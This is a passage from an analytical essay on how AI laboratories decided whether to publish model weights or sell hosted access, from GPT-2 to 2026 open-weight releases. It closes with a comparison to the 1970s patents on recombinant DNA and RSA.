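Leahy announced in June that he would publish his model unless somebody changed his mind. Jack Clark, the head of policy at OpenAI, explained the possible misuses to him in more detail but did not fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, then made a different argument. He conceded that publishing this model would probably do little harm, but said that laboratories needed a norm of taking their time, and that Leahy would be weakening it. Leahy dropped the plan. (His model also turned out to be a good deal worse than OpenAI's.)

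Several companies cooperated too. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated. Nvidia withheld the weights of its own larger model, and Cameron says it did so to avoid bad publicity. Shevlane calls the episode a partial success and estimates that someone with bad intentions would have had to wait four to seven months to download a model similar to the largest GPT-2.

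When OpenAI published that model in November, it cited the small amount of misuse and the benefits it had seen. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision. The restriction had lost much of its effect, and OpenAI had no customers paying for access to GPT-2, so the company had very little to lose by ending it.

### How a research tool became a product

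GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. A user could get it to do a new task by typing a description and a few examples, such as some English words with their French translations. OpenAI's researchers did not want to speed up a race towards more powerful systems, so they held back the GPT-3 paper for months and then released what Cameron called "just a really big, dull paper" in May 2020.

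The commercial service began as a proposal for an internal API. Cameron told Shevlane that some researchers suggested it in about January 2020, because the more colleagues tried a large model, the more they found out about it. People only later thought that it "might be good enough to be like a product". Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron said this gave OpenAI "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Showing that it could make money would also help its relationship with Microsoft.

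This is one person's recollection, and Cameron had reason to present the commercial motive as an afterthought. But the launch announcement of 11 June 2020 also suggests that OpenAI, like many companies with something new to sell, did not know what its product was for and expected customers to find out. OpenAI (2020) invited people to try the service on "virtually any English language task" and to help explore its strengths and limits. The first users included Reddit, the search company Algolia and the study-aid company Quizlet.

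Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper came out, when early users began posting demonstrations of it writing working software. The researchers had tried to keep the model quiet, but the product team needed people to hear about it.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models:

- **Income.** Sales would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
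- **Cost of running the models.** They were so large and so expensive to run that few outside big companies could have used them, and a hosted service would let smaller organisations in.
- **Control of misuse.** OpenAI could respond if a use proved harmful, and could widen access over time, whereas nobody can adjust access to published weights.

The case for keeping GPT-3's weights private rested on income and controlling misuse. The cost of running the model was a good reason to offer a hosted service, but not to withhold the weights, since OpenAI could have published them and small firms would still have used the service. If anything, high running costs reduce the danger of publishing, because most people who might misuse the weights couldn't run them.

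### One gate for billing and safety

Hosted access needs some way of admitting users, and OpenAI could use the same machinery to charge them and to police them.

| Part of the service | Commercial use | Safety use |
|---|---|---|
| Log-in | Identifies whom to charge | Identifies who misused the model |
| Record of text going in and out | Measures how much to charge | Lets staff look for spam or harassment |
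| Review before a customer's application goes live | Shows what customers are building | Lets staff refuse or change risky designs |
| Power to close an account | Enforces payment | Stops misuse |
| Weights held by OpenAI | Prevents customers from running their own copy | Prevents users from removing the restrictions |

A company that already has to meter its customers can monitor them at little extra cost. With GPT-2, OpenAI paid for safeguards without earning any revenue, because lawyers had to negotiate each partner's list of approved uses. The GPT-3 service applied similar conditions to thousands of people through standard terms. A member of the policy team whom Shevlane calls Robin described putting models behind an API as "unfinished business from GPT-2".

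Paid access also gave OpenAI finer control. It could permit a grammar checker and refuse a program that posted on social media, whereas under staged release it could only publish a whole model or withhold it. Its rules prohibited political uses, deception, and applications in sensitive settings such as psychiatry or credit checks. It was wary of open-ended applications, because one that passed whatever users typed to the model would have let them get around every other rule. On safety grounds alone, this was a better design than the staged release of 2019.

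Commercial and safety interests both favor controlling access to a model, but they can conflict over how freely to grant it. In early 2022 the largest version of GPT-3 cost 2 cents per 1,000 tokens, the short chunks of text that the model reads and writes. To earn back a training bill of, say, $5 million at that price, a company would have to sell 250 billion tokens, even if running the model cost nothing. It therefore needs many customers, and strictly reviewing each one slows the business down.

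OpenAI widened access to GPT-3 in steps. At first people had to join a waiting list. In November 2021 OpenAI ended the list for developers in supported countries, crediting its progress on safeguards, though developers still needed approval before launching an application. The safeguards may well have improved enough to justify the change, but more customers also meant more revenue. Commey points out that an outsider cannot infer a laboratory's motives when profit and safety favour the same restriction, and the same is true when both favour relaxing one.

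### Why the gate held

A gate is useful only if people cannot easily walk around it. Shevlane cites estimates that training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, against $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ for GPT-2. The ratio is

$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{2.5 \times 10^{21}} = 124.$$

If each operation cost the same for both models, GPT-2's cost of $25,000 to $50,000 would scale to roughly $3 million to $6 million for GPT-3. This fits Robin's description of GPT-3 as an experiment "in the millions-ish range", and is more than a student can get as a favour from a cloud company. GPT-3 was also too large for a single chip, so anyone replicating it had to split it across many machines, which few people knew how to do.

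Leahy's second attempt at replication shows the difference. He had come to think that researchers needed open access to models like GPT-3 to understand the dangers of later ones, and he helped lead EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteers trying to build one. This time Google could not spare enough chips. By December 2020 the group was ready to give up on a full-sized model. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered to buy the hardware in exchange for help testing it, but a global chip shortage delayed its orders. EleutherAI published a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. GPT-3 was still nearly nine times larger than the second model.

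Customers also had less need for a copy of the model. Earlier models usually needed further training for each task, which was easiest for an engineer who had the weights. With GPT-3, a well-written request was often enough, and from December 2021 customers could do further training on OpenAI's servers. Running the full model privately would have taken hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Leahy said people constantly complained that even EleutherAI's early model, with 2.7 billion parameters, was too big to use.

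Cameron had expected the advantage from computing costs to last "a year, at best", but it lasted about two. In 2022 Meta and BigScience, an international research collaboration, each released the weights of a model about as large as GPT-3, though Meta gave its model only to approved researchers. OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full soon after similar models appeared in 2019, but it did not publish GPT-3, although the argument that withholding the weights would keep such a model out of the wrong hands had become weaker.

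In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which would have been worth far less if anyone could download the model. In March 2021 OpenAI counted more than 300 applications that used GPT-3. AI21, which had followed OpenAI's lead on GPT-2, and the Canadian company Cohere copied the arrangement, training similar models and selling access through an API under similar rules. Shevlane noticed that in AI21's terms of use the company's own name often linked to OpenAI's charter. These companies had learned from OpenAI that selling access could be a business, which gave them a reason not to publish their weights either.

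### Would OpenAI have closed its models anyway?

There is good evidence that costs or intentions might have led to the same outcome without the early decision. That makes one of the four tests in the previous section hard to pass, so this may not be a clean case of path dependence, in which a tool for researchers brought in customers and the customers then made openness too expensive.

In December 2015, OpenAI co-founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman told an interviewer that they wanted AI to be "freely available to everyone". About three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who became chief scientist, wrote privately to them and Greg Brockman, another founder, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that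 sharing would help with recruitment in the short term, and Musk replied to the email with "Yup".

OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024, when Musk was suing it, and chose which emails to include. Still, the email dates from before OpenAI had a product to protect, and it shows that at least some founders expected to withhold research eventually. In its public charter of 2018, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

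In 2016 Sutskever foresaw secrecy, which a laboratory can practise without selling anything. His reason was safety, since a careless developer with a lot of hardware could use published research to build something dangerous. He gave a different reason after OpenAI had closed its models. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a clip from a talk that April, an interviewer asked him whether safety or the need for money had driven the decision. He replied that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, that the field was "in the competitive phase", and that safety would become the reason later. He had told The Verge much the same in March.

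That month OpenAI had released GPT-4 with a technical report that included test results but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as reasons. The GPT-3 paper had included the model's size and described its data. An account of how OpenAI built GPT-4 would have been very useful to a competing laboratory but of little use to a spammer, who could not have afforded to train the model. Competition therefore explains the additional secrecy better than ordinary misuse does. OpenAI could answer that helping other laboratories catch up is itself dangerous, and the delay of the GPT-3 paper suggests that some of its staff believed this before much revenue was at stake. But Sutskever was in a position to know the company's reasons, and he had little to gain from naming the less flattering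 one.

The cost of computing also pushed laboratories toward selling access. Training ever larger models takes far more money than donors usually give, and a laboratory can raise it most easily by selling something that others can't copy. A group of OpenAI's safety researchers left in late 2020 to found Anthropic, which also came to sell hosted access. Many onlookers assumed that commercial pressure at OpenAI had driven them away. If they disliked the company's direction and still ended up with much the same arrangement, the details of how OpenAI got there may have mattered less than the price of computing. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's founders had seen the GPT-3 service work before they built their own.

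The argument for path dependence holds only in a narrower form. OpenAI would probably have become less open and sold some kind of hosted service whatever happened in January 2020. The early choice had more influence on how firmly OpenAI kept its weights private once comparable models were available. By 2022 it had customers, the Microsoft licence and a staff whose work was running a service, so it had more to lose by publishing weights than in 2019. Even so, a company with no history might have kept a valuable model private for the money. OpenAI could also still publish weights when it suited the company, as it did with two smaller language models in August 2025, while keeping hosted access to its best ones.

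A lower training cost for GPT-3 would have done the most to change the outcome. If it had cost as little to train as GPT-2, replicas would have appeared within months, and customers could have gone elsewhere before OpenAI had much of a business to defend. A sponsor with spare chips could have had a similar effect. EleutherAI came close to having a large model in 2021 but had to wait for chip deliveries, and small events like this matter in Arthur's model of adoption. Public money might also have changed the outcome. Clark argued that governments should pay for academics to train very large models, which the academics would have been under pressure to publish. The internal tool of January 2020 looks least important, because Microsoft's investment gave OpenAI a reason to find a product anyway.

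### Musk v. OpenAI

In February 2024, Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that its founders had agreed to build AI as a non-profit and to share the technology with the public, and that the secrecy around GPT-4 broke that agreement. He withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

By the time of the trial in spring 2026, the dispute was mainly about money and corporate form. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had misused $38 million he gave to support a charitable research laboratory, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and accused Microsoft of helping. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had no conditions attached and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to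 The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

The founders had left OpenAI a great deal of room to decide how open to be. They wrote in its 2015 certificate of incorporation that it would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". That promise set no date and no test, so it is hard to enforce, partly because no single act clearly breaks it. The private emails of 2016 make it looser still, because Musk agreed in them that OpenAI need not share its science.

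None of this was tested. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing and never reached the allegations about open source and OpenAI's founding purpose. A commentary from Fudan University therefore read too much into the speed of the verdict when it took it as an indirect sign that those allegations lacked legal support.

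The American Bazaar reported a different cut-off date for each of Musk's claims: August 2021 for breach of trust, November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft and August 2022 for unjust enrichment. Jurors found that any harm to Musk came before these dates. OpenAI had taken most of the steps in this history by August 2021. It created a for-profit arm in March 2019, took $1 billion from Microsoft that July, launched the GPT-3 service in June 2020 and licensed the model to Microsoft in September 2020. GPT-4 and its uninformative technical report came in 2023, after the last cut-off.

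It is hard to object to a gradual change at the right time. Someone who complained in 2019 that OpenAI was abandoning openness would have seen it publish all of GPT-2 by November. In June 2020 OpenAI could have answered that its GPT-3 service was a trial and that it planned to broaden access. Each step was small and had a respectable explanation, and a court might reasonably have asked what the harm was. By 2023 the harm, if there was any, was much easier to see, but the decisions that had led to it were years old. A complaint about the latest step alone would be on time but look minor. If the objector instead treated all the steps as one large wrong, the time limit for complaining may have started with the first of them.

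This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, with a legal deadline added to the practical difficulty of changing course. Courts have good reasons for such deadlines, because memories fade and because employees, investors and customers make plans that assume an arrangement will last. But those plans also make an early choice hard to reverse, so the law starts to protect the arrangement at about the time its effects become clear.

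Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge expected the appeal to be difficult, because the timing of the suit was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding that he had sued too late. He would have to overturn that finding before any court considered whether OpenAI had owed the public its research.

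## Downloadable weights: a release practice that changed with the market

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and built a business on hosted access, but early release decisions have not usually hardened in this way. Several large developers have switched, some by withholding their best models after giving away earlier weights, and others by publishing weights after starting with paid access. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has changed its practice most often.

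### LLaMA, the leak and Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta sent copies to those it approved. Because Meta did not host the model for them, it could not control what they did with it. On 3 March somebody posted a download link for the weights on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful model of its kind to reach the public so far.

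An approval list protects a download only as well as its least reliable member does. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the file. The chance of at least one leak would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Within two weeks, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, free software that could run LLaMA on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had spent less than $600 turning the smallest version of the model into a chatbot called Alpaca. In June the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk and how it was updating its policies given the model's "unrestrained availability".

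After the leak, Meta could no longer control who had LLaMA, but it could have moved to hosted access for its next model, as OpenAI had after GPT-2. Instead, in July 2023, it published the weights of Llama 2 and let most businesses use them for free. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which affected only a few companies of roughly Meta's size. It also barred everyone from using the model's output to improve a competing language model, and a separate policy listed forbidden uses.

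Meta was already sharing its technology before the leak. It had given approved researchers access to OPT-175B in 2022, and for years it had given away important software, including PyTorch, which researchers everywhere use to build models. The leak probably mattered more because it showed how much work outsiders would do on a good model if they had the weights, and Meta lost nothing it had planned to sell.

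### How giving a model away can pay

A company can profit from a free model if it sells a complement, something people want more of when the model gets cheaper. For Amazon, that complement is rented computing. When it released a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026, customers could download the weights or pay to use the model through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that the standard Bedrock version produces more than 400 tokens a second, and that a faster mode on Amazon's newest chips, so far open to only some customers, reaches 2,200. The quickest way to run the free model is therefore on Amazon's hardware. Nvidia had a similar reason to publish code for training language models in 2019.

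Outside developers also improve a published model and write software for it, and the company can use both. Researchers like their work to be visible, so publishing helps with recruitment. A company that is behind can use free weights to win users from the leader and hold down the leader's prices.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave several of these reasons in a public letter in July 2024. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system the way its phone apps depend on Apple's. He also wrote that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models.

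That last reason holds only while it is true of the company. Suppose publishing a model brings in $30 million a year through complements, recruitment and outside work. Let $A$ be what the company earns each year from hosted access to the model, in millions of dollars, and let $s$ be the share of that income it would lose to free copies. Publishing pays when

$$30 > sA.$$

A company that sells no access gains the full $30 million from publishing its weights. A company that earns $100 million from access to a leading model, and would lose 60% of that by publishing, ends up $30 million worse off. But if a competitor publishes an equally good model first, most of the customers who wanted weights leave, and the company's income from access falls to $50 million. Publishing might then cost it only 10% of that, or $5 million, leaving it $25 million ahead.

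The figures are invented, but the inequality suggests that a company should publish when it is behind, stop when it takes the lead or comes to rely on selling access, and release older models once free competitors have caught up with them. It can do all this without changing its beliefs about openness.

### The reversals

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more capable AI would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. The following April Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without publishing the weights. In August it published Glimmer, a much smaller model derived from Muse Spark.

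On 2 September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and claimed to have caught up with its main competitors (Wheatley, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). It would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 12 October it announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Three days later it published Muse Spark Open, an older version of Muse Spark than the September release (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026).

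Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that the company does not usually open its most powerful models, for reasons of safety and capability. Sina's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, contrasted this with a podcast five weeks earlier, in which Zuckerberg had called it extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models without making them public. The two statements may conflict less than they seem to, because Zuckerberg named no company and may have meant models that nobody outside the laboratory can use at all.

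Meta's finances had changed too. Meta now offers developers hosted access to Muse models through its own API, which weakens the argument Zuckerberg made in 2024. In Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), an interview about the launch, he recalled committing something like $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the models. Advertising may still repay that money, but Meta has good reason to look for other income after spending so much.

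OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, toward releasing weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that performed close to OpenAI's best at the time. Within days Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. On 5 August OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It said it wanted to reach people who could not afford or use hosted models, and to have the world build on American technology. Both gpt-oss models were weaker than the ones OpenAI sold, so releasing them put little of its income at risk.

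The French company Mistral has switched between releasing its models' weights and withholding them. It became known in 2023 for small downloadable models, but in early 2024 it kept the weights of its first flagship model, Mistral Large, closed and sold access to it. In October 2026 it published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, describes the release as a challenge to Chinese dominance in open-weight models.

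Amazon kept its earlier Nova models closed, and Ergo, a model for coding agents, is its first with open weights (Faisal, 2026). Amazon (2026) said that customers had asked for open weights because these put them "in control of their AI", whether they wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. It is believable that customers want this, but that doesn't explain why Amazon agreed, and sales of computing seem the more likely reason.

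Chinese laboratories have released weights the most consistently. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the releases have continued despite predictions since R1 that the Chinese government would force the laboratories to close their models. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. In a speech that July, Xi Jinping encouraged openness and sharing but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster reads this as an old formula that leaves the balance between openness and control undecided.

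| Company | Earlier practice | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Published its main Llama models from July 2023 | Keeps Muse Wonder closed and publishes an older model |
| OpenAI | Published no language model's weights between 2019 and August 2025 | Has published gpt-oss, but only sells access to its strongest models |
| Mistral | Published small models, then closed its first flagship | Publishes its flagship, Large 4 |
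| Amazon | Sold access to closed Nova models | Publishes Ergo and also sells access to it |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Published their main models | Continue to publish, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |

These changes are strong evidence that company policies on releasing weights were not locked in. Companies of very different sizes could switch without much difficulty, some within a year or two. But not every company switched. Anthropic still sells access to its Claude models, and OpenAI and Meta have changed how they release weaker models more readily than their best ones. Companies seem more reluctant to give up hosted access to a leading model, probably because it brings in revenue directly.

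### Changing the policy but not the past

A company can change its policy for the next model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Even if Meta never published another model, Llama 2 and Muse Spark Open would still be in circulation.

Altman gave this permanence as a reason when he delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model to be better at biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Experiments like this can supply some of the evidence that hosted use does not, because they test what someone could do with the weights on their own machines. But researchers can only test the attacks they think of, and better retraining methods may appear after the weights are out.

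Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes additional safety training for the published version and points developers to tools for training the model further. Further training is a large part of the appeal of open weights, but it can also remove safety training. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, which makes it easier to run than its size suggests. Meta says two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it, far less hardware than Moonshot recommended for Kimi K3 three months earlier. Expensive hardware limits misuse of published weights for a while, but the developer can't control how long that lasts.

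One company's caution also does little to limit the risks from weights that another company has published. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall argues that the popularity of Chinese models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. As with GPT-3 in 2022, once people can download an equally capable model, keeping a model private protects the developer's income more than public safety.

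A company may find it easier to stop releasing weights because those it has already released can't be recalled. A customer with its own copy can keep using it after the developer stops releasing new ones, whereas a firm that has built its software on a hosted model has to worry that the supplier will withdraw it. The customer with the weights loses only the improvements in later models, so it has less reason to fight the change.

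### Expectations and profit

Some evidence suggests that openness became entrenched. By publishing Llama 2 and its successors, Meta taught developers to expect free models, and they built tools that made the next release more useful. Meta's October 2026 announcement lists llama.cpp, which Gerganov wrote for the model that leaked, among the programs that can run Muse Spark Open. Even after closing its best model, Meta released an open one within three days, and Wang said it was important to keep releasing good open models. According to Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026), the release fulfilled an earlier promise to make Meta's technology widely available.

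A company that published a competitive American open-weight model could expect plenty of developers to use it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert finds that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), he counts more than 20 Chinese open models that would have been ahead of the best Western one without that week's releases by Meta and the American start-up Reflection.

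But although developers' expectations led Meta to release a model, it was not Meta's best, and the terms have become stricter. Lambert reports that any business with total revenue above $20 million a month ($240 million a year) needs a separate licence to deploy Muse Spark Open. This covers far more companies than Llama 2's limit of 700 million users. Products must also display the words "Built with Muse", and the conditions extend to the model's output. Lambert thinks many users will ignore the licence and that Meta will pursue only the worst violations. If he is right, developers will complain about the terms but use the model anyway, so their expectations put little pressure on Meta to improve them.

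The revenue threshold helps to separate Meta's motives. Wang's two reasons for keeping the strongest models closed support the same decision about Muse Wonder, so that decision cannot show which mattered more. The release of Muse Spark Open does not show this either. The model was less capable than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download, so publishing it carried little additional risk to the public and little commercial cost. But a rule that exempts small businesses and charges large ones has no plausible safety purpose, since a criminal group would easily qualify for the free licence. It does let Meta publish the weights and still collect money from firms that run the model for paying customers. Lambert says other open-weight developers have adopted similar thresholds for this purpose.

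European law is a weaker explanation. Kitson connects Meta's release with the EU's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. But the exemption excludes models that pose systemic risks, and Muse Spark Open's restrictions on use would make it hard to call open source. Glimmer, which Meta published under a standard open-source licence, fits the exemption much better.

Foster expects openness to last and perhaps expand because firms compete for technological leadership. He calls this "strategic market openness". If he is right, the practice could survive across the industry even as individual companies adopt and abandon it. That describes 2025 and 2026 quite well. While Meta withheld its strongest model, Amazon and Mistral were publishing theirs, and developers who wanted weights had more choice at the end of 2026 than at the beginning.

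The commercial account fits Meta, OpenAI and Amazon better than the idea that developers' expectations bound them. None of the three published the weights of a model that led the field while earning large sums from access to it. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo solved 65% of tasks, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85%.

Moonshot is the hardest case for that account to explain. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on one public coding test, DeepSWE, but was far behind the best of them on a test of scientific work. Moonshot may have published its weights anyway because it still trails overall and needs users, or because Chinese policy favours openness for now. Developers' expectations would be a much more convincing explanation if Moonshot took a clear lead, came to depend on selling access, and still published its best weights.

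## Patents: recombinant DNA and public-key cryptography

In 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but required large businesses to get a separate licence. Patents are an older way to publish a technology and charge for its use. American universities patented two important discoveries of the 1970s. Recombinant DNA is a method of joining genes from different organisms and copying them in bacteria. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. In both cases the inventors published their work, some people thought it was dangerous, and a university applied for a patent before anyone knew what the discovery was worth.

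Stanford licensed recombinant DNA to hundreds of companies, but MIT gave one company control of RSA, the best-known form of public-key cryptography. Programmers who wanted to give encryption software away spent years working around the RSA patent.

### How a patent turns publication into paid use

American patent law at the time worked like this:

1. The inventors publish their method and have one year to apply for a patent. In most other countries, publishing first rules a patent out.
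2. Their application describes the method in enough detail for another expert to repeat it.
3. The Patent Office decides whether the method is new, useful and not obvious. If it is, the office grants a patent for 17 years.
4. During those years the owner can sue anyone in the United States who uses the method without permission, even someone who discovered it independently.
5. Users therefore pay the owner for a licence, which is in effect a promise not to sue them.
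6. The patent expires, and anyone can use the method for free.

OpenAI could charge for GPT-3 because nobody else had the weights, whereas a patent owner can charge even people who already know how the method works, as long as it can find them and afford to sue.

Because of the one-year limit, universities must decide whether to apply while an invention's commercial value is still very uncertain. Suppose an application costs $20,000 and has a 2% chance of leading to a patent that earns $10 million. The application would earn $200,000 on average, ten times its cost, although it would most likely earn nothing. The university has good reason to apply first and decide later how to use the patent, because it can always abandon the patent or let everyone use it for free, but it cannot apply after the deadline.

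### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

Bacteria often carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that they copy as they multiply. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cut a plasmid open, inserted foreign DNA and put the ring back into bacteria, which copied the foreign DNA along with the plasmid. They and John Morrow, a Stanford graduate student, then did the same with frog DNA. The bacteria also transcribed the frog DNA into RNA, a step towards making proteins, which suggested that bacteria might one day produce human hormones such as insulin.

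Another Stanford student, Janet Mertz, had planned a similar experiment two years earlier. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how she wanted to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she mentioned this at a summer course in 1971, the instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed that the bacteria might become dangerous to people, and Mertz never did the experiment.

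In July 1974 her supervisor, Paul Berg, and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists to stop giving bacteria new kinds of drug resistance and to stop joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The letter also urged caution with animal DNA in general. Cohen and Boyer signed it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and scientists everywhere observed it.

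About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide which experiments could resume and with what precautions. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said at the opening that they would not discuss the genetic engineering of humans or military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to ask who should control the research and who would benefit from it, but decided against it. Keeping to technical questions probably made it easier to reach agreement in three and a half days. It also meant that the scientists settled the safety rules without discussing who would own the technique, although Stanford had applied for a patent on it three months earlier.

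In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, and private companies did so voluntarily.

### Stanford's application and its critics

Stanford applied for a patent because of a newspaper article. A few weeks before Berg's letter appeared, *The New York Times* reported on the frog experiment and the prospect of bacterial factories. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life*, Stanford's news director clipped the story, and it reached Niels Reimers, head of the university's licensing office. Cohen was reluctant until Reimers argued that private industry would otherwise collect all the profit. The scientists' first paper had appeared in November 1973, so Stanford had until November 1974 to apply, and it applied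 that month.

Morrow and Robert Helling, who had each written one of the papers with Cohen and Boyer, refused to sign statements that they were not co-inventors. Helling thought even the narrowest list of inventors should include both of them and Mertz. Morrow asked how Stanford could patent work the NIH had largely paid for, and insisted that other scientists must be free to use the method. Stanford's biochemists also worried about how it would look for the university to claim the technique while some of its scientists were asking everyone else to slow down.

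Reimers discussed these complaints with Berg and his colleagues two weeks before Asilomar. They considered dropping the patent or giving it to Research Corporation, an organisation that managed patents for universities. Stanford went ahead, but said neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally. Berg feared that publicity about the patent would disrupt the safety discussions, and few people at the conference knew about it. Helling did know, and later recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it with him there.

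Stanford also defended the patent as a safety measure. Reimers told the NIH in August 1974 that the university would administer it carefully to prevent misuse, though he admitted that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint. In June 1976 Cohen told a symposium that Stanford intended to make industrial licensees follow the NIH guidelines. The plan had merit because the NIH could set conditions only on work it paid for, while a patent covers everyone in the country, including companies that take no public money.

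But Stanford had no patent to enforce until December 1980. By then companies had been working with recombinant DNA for several years, and the NIH had begun to relax its guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that the patent controlled how anyone used the technology. He points out that scientists at UCSF, which was to share the income from the patent, broke the NIH's guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene.

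### Cheap licences for everyone

Boyer founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, after the Patent Office indicated it would accept most of Stanford's claims to the method. Other companies soon followed, but *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* describes their prospects as uncertain, partly because nobody knew what would happen to the patent. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living organisms they had altered. The Patent Office granted Stanford's first patent on 2 December 1980.

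Stanford offered a non-exclusive licence to any company that wanted one. In 1981 a licence cost $10,000 on signing and at least $10,000 a year, plus a small percentage of sales. Non-profit researchers did not have to pay. By the end of 2001, Stanford and the University of California had granted licences to 468 companies and earned $255 million, an average of about $545,000 per company.

The low price also protected a patent that had a known weakness. Leaving out a true co-inventor can make an American patent invalid, and Morrow and Helling had both said in writing that Stanford's list was wrong. Suppose a company would owe $F$ over the life of its licence, a legal challenge would cost it $K$, and the challenge would succeed with probability $w$. If it loses, it pays for the licence anyway. Fighting is cheaper than signing only if

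$$K + (1-w)F < F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad K < wF.$$

Stanford charged each company so little that none had much reason to challenge the patent's validity in court. A company that signed at the end of 1981 and never sold a product would have paid about $170,000 by the time the patent expired. Even with a 50% chance of winning, it should have gone to court only if the whole case cost less than $85,000. A company with a very successful drug owed much more and had a better reason to fight, but a victory would have freed its competitors from paying too.

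### Public-key cryptography and the 1977 letter

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed giving each person a pair of keys. Anyone could encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key could decrypt it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do this in 1977, and named it RSA after themselves.

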